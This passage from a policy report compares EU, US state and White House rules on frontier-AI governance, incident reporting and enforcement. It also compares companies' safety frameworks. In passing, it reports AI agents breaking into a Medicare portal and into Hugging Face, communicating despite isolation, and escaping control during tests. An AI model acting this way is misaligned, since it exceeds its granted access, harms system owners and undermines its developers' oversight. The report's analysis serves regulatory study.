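| California | 4 August | 27 August |

Under the Code, OpenAI would also have had to update the AI Office on the Medicare breach by 14 September, four days after it emailed Services Australia.

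It is uncertain whether the incident triggered the Code's reporting deadline, partly because the Code does not define a "serious" cybersecurity breach. OpenAI acknowledged in its email that the model could make the Medicare server carry out instructions without an account or password. But Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company is easier to call serious.

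The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringements of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. It doesn't list cybersecurity breaches separately, and the Code accepts that the Act's definitions prevail over its own. OpenAI could therefore argue that it need not report a breach that causes none of those harms, although the Code's five-day deadline for breaches would then have little effect.

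OpenAI could also argue that the Act's duties concern models on the EU market, while this incident involved an unreleased model accessing a server in Australia. But Commitment 9 covers a model's entire life, including development. The Code also does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If a security analyst's suspicion is enough, the reporting period may have begun before the dates in the table. If an executive must know, a company could delay the deadline by escalating slowly, which would defeat the deadline's purpose.

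California's reporting deadline probably did not apply to the Medicare breach. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage, and the agent got around the portal's controls, not OpenAI's. The Hugging Face case comes closer to the definition of a reportable incident, because the agents communicated despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. A regulator would still have to show that this was deception and that it demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, since METR describes this one as a test of hacking ability.

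Even reports filed on time might not have reached the Australian government. The Code requires reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities under the AI Act. California's law lets officials forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Neither expressly requires a company whose model has broken into a system to warn that system's owner. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and elsewhere. Such a duty would have helped Services Australia only if it had required OpenAI to warn the agency directly, with a deadline that started when OpenAI's security team first identified the breach.

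## What do American state laws and the White House accord add?

The reporting and whistleblower rules in California, New York and Illinois are part of broader laws on how large developers manage catastrophic risk. These laws apply even to companies that never signed the Code, but they are much vaguer than the Code about who inside a company must do what. The White House accord is not legally binding and its terms fit on one page, but unlike the three state laws, it calls for an independent board committee.

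### One template for three states

California's SB 53 is based on recommendations from experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing a more demanding bill, SB 1047. An analysis by the California Legislature describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and two have since followed it.

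New York's legislators had already passed their own bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced much of the law's text with language from California's. Illinois based its law on those of California and New York.

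All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In Illinois, a smaller frontier developer must report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

The revenue test leaves a gap because a start-up could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on an extremely capable model, sell almost nothing, and escape the framework duty until the year after its sales passed $500 million. New York's original text would have covered that start-up because it applied a $100 million threshold to the cost of computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In findings that Emerging Technology Observatory's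 *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, California's legislators accepted that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

California's law already applies. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty in Illinois doesn't start until 1 January 2028. That delay may not matter much, since a large developer will normally have already published a framework for California. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states.

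### What the framework must describe

A large frontier developer must write, follow and publish a safety framework. The text that the Illinois General Assembly engrossed before final passage lists ten subjects on which the developer must describe its approach:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
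- reducing the risks that its assessments find;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model parameters from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- setting up internal governance practices;
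- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The framework has to address only catastrophic risk, which is narrower than systemic risk under the Code. The harm must meet the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. Harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the Code must consider, isn't on the list.

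The pathogen coaching in the earlier example could fall under the first of these, but the Illinois text excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form. A developer could argue that each step its model explained was already in a published paper. That argument is weak if novices failed with the papers but succeeded with the model, because the coaching is what helped them. However, the developer would need to have run that comparison, and the text does not require it to.

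The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Describing a structure or choosing one

The framework provision's only line on organisation covers "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The provision does not mention a board committee, a risk officer or an internal auditor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill sent to the governor, also lists internal governance only as one of the framework's subjects.

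This is the central difference from the Code. The laboratory where the head of safety reports to the head of research would lose the Code's presumption and have to defend its arrangement to the AI Office. Under the state laws, it can publish the same arrangement and comply by following it. A state attorney general could object that a safety team under the head of research cannot "ensure implementation", but the statutes have no list of roles to compare the arrangement with. In Illinois, the outside auditor's report could provide some evidence.

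| | The Code's standard arrangement | State laws | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named board role | Board committee or independent body | None | Independent board committee |
| Separate risk officer | Yes, except in smaller firms | None | None |
| Internal audit | Yes, or an equivalent | None | Internal team that checks the controls |
| Outside audit | As appropriate | Every year in Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, but no set frequency |
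| Disclosure to regulator | Framework, Model Reports, incidents | Incidents and, at least in California and Illinois, summaries of internal-use risk | None |
| Disclosure to public | Summaries, where necessary | Framework and transparency reports | None in the four layers |

State law does make the company's own description binding. If the laboratory with a chief risk officer writes in its published framework that the board's risk committee must hear any objection from that officer before a launch, and the chief executive then skips that step, the company has broken the law as well as its own policy. A signatory of the Code that copies its European arrangement into its Californian framework therefore turns a voluntary structure into a legal duty. Meta refused to sign the Code, but its revenue is far above $500 million, so California's law applies to it once it trains a model above the computing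 threshold.

The same mechanism gives companies a reason to promise less. A regulator can enforce each precise sentence in a framework, while a vague one such as "senior leaders review significant risks" is nearly impossible to break. A company can also withdraw a promise that has become inconvenient. If the laboratory deleted the sentence about objections on 1 June and launched its model on 11 June, it would have until 1 July to publish the change and its reasons. A regulator might argue that the laboratory had to follow the published version until it published the new one. The Illinois text does not settle this, but a rule that changes to launch procedures take effect only on publication would.

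New York's requirements may eventually become more specific, because its law gives rulemaking authority to a new state office (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers and already has staff who examine boards and risk officers. It is uncertain how far the office's rules may go beyond the statute's disclosure duties.

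### Models that a company uses only internally

The state laws are stronger than the Code on internal use because states can learn about a model's risks before it goes on the market. California and Illinois both require large developers to send them summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that the signed Illinois law kept this duty. Under the engrossed text, the summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

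If the laboratory finished its model in January and launched it in June, the Illinois emergency management agency could learn by April about the risks of the model's internal use. The public would not, because summaries of these risks are exempt from public-records requests and only officials who need them may see them.

How much the agency learns will depend on how often the company assesses its internal use, because the duty covers a summary of "any assessment" and a company that made none in a given quarter would have nothing to send. The company must follow what its framework promises about these assessments, but it wrote that promise itself. The Illinois text also does not define "internal use". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and OpenAI could argue that testing a model is different from using it. That reading would exclude some of the most dangerous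 situations from the summaries, and it fits badly with a provision that expressly mentions models circumventing oversight.

### Transparency reports

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer may put this information in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with their models.

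The Illinois text requires the large developers' summaries to be machine-readable, so outsiders can more easily check claims across many models. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

In the pathogen example, readers of the report would learn that the company had tested for biological risk, broadly what it found, and whether outsiders had helped. They would probably not learn why it chose a safety margin of five points. The Code requires the company to explain that choice in its Model Report, but the public sees at most a summary of that document. The American laws guarantee the public a minimum of information about a released model and give the regulator little more. A California official who doubted the margin would first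 have to ask for material that the AI Office would already have.

### The four layers of the accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord therefore concerns today's most advanced models, whether or not any machine ever surpasses human intelligence.

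Each company agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. First, internal controls must monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and must prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team must check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator must assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board must oversee the work, receive reports from everyone involved and ensure that the company acts on their findings.

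The accord only partly matches the Three Lines Model. The people who run the internal controls belong to the first line, along with the engineers whose models they monitor. The board committee performs the oversight that sits above all three lines, and the auditor adds assurance from outside the company.

The internal team is harder to classify. It tests whether controls work, as internal auditors do, and the accord refers to "internal and external auditors" when it lists who reports to the committee. But the team must also make sure problems get fixed. An internal auditor can do that by following up with the engineers, but if the team has to design the repairs, it would later be auditing its own work. The accord does not require the team to be independent of the executives, though reporting directly to the committee gives it some protection. The final version of the Code does not guarantee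 internal auditors that protection.

The accord leaves out most of the second line. It gives nobody the task of challenging the business on whether a risk is acceptable. In the disputed launch, the internal team and the outside auditor could confirm that the filter ran in every product and that staff answered its alerts. But the accord creates no officer to object, as the chief risk officer did, that a two-day test was too short. A director on the committee might still ask about the test, as one did in the example, but only if someone had told the committee how long it lasted.

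### Deadlines for the first steps

On 3 December 2026, the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories, including SpaceX in place of xAI. According to a Reuters summary of the White House statement, carried by the broadcaster CNA, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

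The auditor starts a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first there will be no common standards to audit against. The board committee may also meet too early to learn much. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid audit review takes six to eight weeks, so an auditor who started on 31 December would finish in mid-February at the earliest. Unless a company already had an auditor at work, the committee's first review of compliance would have to rely on plans and executives' reports.

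*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor as writing that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. Deadlines help because they establish when a commitment is overdue. But the reported commitments do not require companies to name their auditors or publish the findings, so outsiders may find it difficult to tell in January which companies have kept their commitments.

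### What the accord leaves open

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so the companies being audited will write the standards for their own audits. The four layers also set no limit on acceptable risk, no frequency for audits and no criteria for independence. A company could count an old friend of the chief executive as an independent director, or a firm that earns most of its income from the company as an independent auditor.

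Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine, and said that AI firms should police themselves. The best argument for this approach is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, their outside auditors will be in place a year before the Illinois audit duty begins. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard within weeks when a new kind of failure appears, as happened in the summer of 2026, while New York took nine months to get from passing its first text to the final one. The leaders signed in person and in public, so withdrawing would be embarrassing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose company had rejected the Code, called the accord "a significant positive step".

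But embarrassment is a weak sanction against a company that fears falling behind its competitors, and the accord is likely to matter most when following it would delay an important launch. The six signatories also don't include any Chinese developer, or Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the Code. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, objected to relying on voluntary measures in June 2026, when discussing an earlier executive order under which companies may choose to show their models to the government before release. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* quotes him as saying that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and that the government needs the power to block dangerous releases.

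A voluntary start is reasonable while nobody knows which controls work best, and the accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. But that uncertainty is a poor reason to keep the results secret. If six companies each try a different kind of control and publish nothing, legislators will know little more in 2028 than they do now.

The state laws may give the accord some indirect force. A developer that claimed an independent auditor had approved its controls, when no audit had taken place, would risk breaking Illinois's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, though it could avoid that risk by making no announcement.

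### Could federal law override the states?

Under the American constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule known as pre-emption. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the three state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the administration has since tried other ways to block such laws.

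An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* reports that the order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment's free speech protections by forcing developers to disclose information. This could matter for all three states, because they chose disclosure as the gentlest form of regulation.

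In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law either, but the administration can still discourage new ones. In Utah, a Republican wrote a bill much like California's law, and a house committee approved it without dissent. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

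Congress could settle the matter through the FRONTIER Act, which two House members, one from each party, introduced in July 2026. It covers developers of models above 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. Its effect on laws already in force would depend on how "new" is interpreted. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, published a summary that replaces the ban with a federal minimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could then keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one. She has not released the full text.

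The election makes the weaker form of pre-emption more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and take control in January. Trump can still veto a bill.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at a panel on 1 December that companies need one set of rules for all 50 states and that inconsistent rules hurt small firms most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would also give companies a common standard. Schruers's concern carries less weight for the laws of California, New York and Illinois than for state AI laws in general, because these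 three states' laws share most of their wording and their framework duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Illinois's engrossed text lets a developer comply with federal rules instead of the state's if the state agency finds them at least as strict on incident reporting and similarly effective against catastrophic risk. The federal rules must also require independent audits, so a federal law without that requirement could replace the Illinois law only if Congress overrode the state law.

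## How are the duties enforced?

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois enforce their states' laws. Nobody enforces the White House accord. The Commission can impose by far the largest fines, but it could not use its powers over model providers until 2 August 2026.

### The Commission's powers, step by step

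A case would normally begin with a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask for the documents a provider must draw up under the Act, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. According to Mondaq, a complaint from a firm that builds on the model can also lead to a request.

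The power to request documents is probably the most useful one for enforcing the governance duties. In the disputed launch, the AI Office could ask for the chief risk officer's objection, the risk committee's minutes and the yearly framework assessment, which the company might not otherwise send.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may also do so to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission can demand access to the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, even beyond the access the company's own employees have. It can make the company switch off logs that would record what the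 evaluators do. It may also appoint outside experts, and when it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in the previous 12 months.

Investigators would want to question the employees involved to find out why a company ignored its risk officer. AP reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff. However, Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises as powers over certain AI systems, such as a product that a company builds on its own model. Articles 91 to 93 mention neither power. The AI Office might be able to question the same employees by inspecting the company's chatbot, but the company would probably contest this.

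The Commission may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask for steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but there is no mention of Article 55. The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". On this wording, to get a provider to appoint an independent risk officer, the Commission would have to evaluate the model first or rely on the threat of a fine.

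The AI Office can get around the gap by negotiating. It can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can then make any commitments the provider offers to reduce systemic risk legally binding. For example, the provider might promise that its risk committee will hear every objection from the chief risk officer before a launch. The Commission could refuse an offer that was too vague to check, and could reopen a closed case if the provider broke its promise.

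Under *Article 101* of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million. To be fined, a provider must have intentionally or negligently broken the Act, ignored an information request, given an incomplete answer, refused access to a model or failed to carry out a requested measure.

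The company has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends. Each investigative step restarts that five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Such a case would end long after the public had started using the model. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. But the Act's articles on the Commission's enforcement powers do not mention interim measures, so a provider could argue that a procedural regulation cannot create them.

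### How signing the Code changes a provider's position

The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code and, according to IAPP, has also offered them a "reduced administrative burden". Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but the article does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A signatory that kept most of its commitments would presumably pay less, but the Commission could also treat a broken commitment as evidence that the company knew what it should have done.

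Gilbert + Tobin note that a company that refuses to sign the Code must show how its other measures ensure compliance. The safest way would probably be to go through the Code measure by measure and explain what the company does instead. For example, if its safety team reports to the head of research, it would have to show who else can challenge that person. Nobody could accuse the company of breaking a promise to follow the Code, but it would not know in advance which alternatives the Commission would accept.

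In either case, the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. A signatory that forgot the yearly notice about its whistleblower policy would depart from the Code, but to fine it, the Commission would still have to connect that lapse to one of the four duties in Article 55.

### What the Commission has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before telling the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. When its powers took effect, the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office, AP reported. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

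The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday, which may be when the requests became widely known. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted on LinkedIn that weekend about enforcing the Act.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models received a separate set about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

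Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a provider into thinking it need not reply. Companies do not have to answer "simple" requests about AI systems, according to Mondaq, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a model provider that fails to comply with a request under Article 91.

None of these accounts mentions questions about boards, risk officers or internal audit. The AI Office can find out who holds each role from a signatory's framework. But to learn whether those people have any influence, it would have to ask about particular decisions, such as the last launch a risk officer objected to.

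On 9 November, Virkkunen told journalists that the AI Office had sent further questions about AI incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

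Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, a problem that heavier fines for late reports would not fix.

OpenAI and Anthropic's replies to the Commission's requests arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine.

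Any case will have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This position is awkward because a duty to prevent escapes achieves little if it begins only after an escape. Bloomberg's sources suggest a better argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it expressly covers risks from a model's development, although the Act also exempts some research.

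The Commission also faces political pressure from President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Despite such complaints, the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The Commission may find it harder to gather enough information to bring a good case. Uuk reports on an open letter from several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. According to etailment, the Commission is already setting up secure environments for testing advanced models. These will help it check claims about what a model can do, but it would need documents and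 witnesses to check how a company decided to release one.

### How much would a violation cost?

In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to Latham & Watkins. The maximum penalties below come from the firm's comparison of the three state laws. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be 3% of that, or $1.2 billion.

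| Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Maximum for this company | Time it needs to earn that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | 11 days |
| California attorney general | $1 million | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| New York attorney general (from 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million | 39 minutes |
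| Illinois attorney general (from 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million | 39 minutes |

The European maximum is 400 times the highest state penalty for a single violation. A state could pursue several violations at once, but New York or Illinois would need about 400 to reach the European maximum.

Suppose proper testing would delay a launch by a month and cost this company $100 million in profit. Skipping the tests would be cheaper even if the company were certain to pay a $3 million penalty. The maximum European fine would deter the company if the chance of paying it were above roughly 8%. However, the Commission must keep fines proportionate, and a $200 million fine would deter the company only if the chance of paying it were above 50%.

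The state penalties may still have indirect effects. A court's finding that a company ignored its own safety rules would embarrass it and could help people who later sue it for damages. But a company that considered only the penalty would have little reason to delay a valuable launch.

Of the three state laws, only California's applied in 2026. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating, but she did not say which ones or under which laws. A state could also investigate a break-in under its ordinary laws on hacking or consumer protection.

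### Why a vague framework is safer for the company

The state laws require a company to follow its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose two laboratories in California launch the pathogen model after a two-day test, and neither tells its directors that the chief risk officer objected. The first laboratory's framework requires a ten-day test and a hearing before the risk committee, while the second's requires "appropriate testing" and "senior review". California could seek up to $2 million from the first laboratory if it counted two violations, but it would struggle to prove that the second had violated anything.

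Higher penalties alone would give providers more reason to make vague promises, because only precise promises would become riskier. The law has to make vague promises risky too. The states' list of required subjects helps only a little, since a sentence or two on each may be enough to comply.

The Code goes further by requiring measurable risk tiers and a state-of-the-art framework. The AI Office could compare the second laboratory's framework with those of other signatories and conclude that a promise of "appropriate testing" falls short, even if the laboratory kept it. This comparison works best while at least one leading company writes precise rules. If all of them became vaguer, the Office would have to take its standard from research or other industries. Companies that haven't signed the Code face a narrower test, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art methods for evaluating models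 but not for organising the company.

A company can easily report full adherence to a vague framework, but the Code also requires it to assess each year whether the framework is adequate for its models. An honest assessor would have to admit that "senior review" does not guarantee that anyone hears the risk officer. But the company assesses itself, and it has an obvious reason to judge its framework generously. An outsider will conduct the annual audit in Illinois but will not judge whether the framework is strict enough.

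California and Illinois both ban misleading statements, but these bans have a more limited effect. A laboratory would violate them if it claimed that its directors review every objection when they had never seen one. A claim of "appropriate testing" is closer to an opinion, so it is harder to prove misleading, and a company that says nothing about objections hasn't misled anyone about them. The bans may even encourage vagueness, since a detailed description gives the attorney general more statements to check.

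The Commission's information requests are harder to evade because an incomplete answer can lead to a fine. If the AI Office asked the second laboratory how long its test had lasted and who had objected to the launch, the laboratory would risk a fine by replying only that the testing was appropriate. But the Office would have to know to ask those questions, and a framework that mentions neither test lengths nor objections gives it little guidance.

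## What have the companies built so far?

Several AI companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of developers promised to publish one each. Twelve had done so by the time SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, compared the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Six others had not, including Mistral AI, which has signed the Code.

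### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

SaferAI scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 scores. A score of 50% means the framework covers a point in moderate detail but leaves important gaps. Firm promises score higher than sentences with "may" in them. The criteria follow the proposal by Campos and colleagues and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

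| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% |

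A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score three times the median overall and nearly four times the median on governance.

Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to proceed with a model. Far fewer name anyone who could challenge the decision. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and eight companies scored zero on this point. Only G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had a formal risk committee of managers. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver clearly described a board committee responsible for AI risk.

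Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework refers to independent internal audit but does not specify whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check procedures. External audits were somewhat more common. G42 promised annual audits, and Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews of whether it had followed its own procedures.

These scores are based on companies' written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, where such results usually appear. A company with strong internal checks but a framework with little detail would score badly. SaferAI also scored whether a practice was present, so a committee with close ties to the chief executive could score as high as an independent one.

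The scoring standard is partly SaferAI's own, since Campos and Papadatos worked on both the proposal and the study. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, but it disclosed this and published its reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether G42's high governance score is fair.

SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but other ratings reversed that order. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators in six domains, also ranked Google DeepMind higher. These two ratings count safety research and model cards as well as frameworks. Google DeepMind apparently does better when raters look at its work than when they look at its promises.

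### Who decides at Anthropic

The study scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's public models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

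The Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent to a chief risk officer at any of these companies. The officer approves decisions about models, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, interprets its unclear passages and receives reports of violations. SaferAI could not tell from the 2025 text whether the officer makes decisions or challenges them. The current text suggests both, which is awkward because an officer who has approved a launch is poorly placed to object to it. Unlike the Code's standard arrangement, the policy also does not bar the officer from running research or product development.

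In the earlier example of a disputed launch, the chief risk officer could only object to the five-point safety margin. Anthropic's officer could withhold approval, which is more power than the Code guarantees. The policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If they agreed on the five-point margin and only the biology lead objected, the directors might not see the objection until months after the launch, in the material that accompanies the next Risk Report. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy does not require the directors to see the internal criticism first. Under the 2025 version, as SaferAI read it, the Trust received such material before deployment.

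One exception applies when Anthropic argues that its model adds little risk because competitors' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also singles out this additional oversight. The requirement applies the strongest check to the reasoning most convenient for the company. But it depends on someone first judging that the argument plays a major role, and the policy does not give that task to the board or the Trust.

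The Trust gained other powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), it can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything except confidential information. This goes beyond the 2025 frameworks, none of which contained a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

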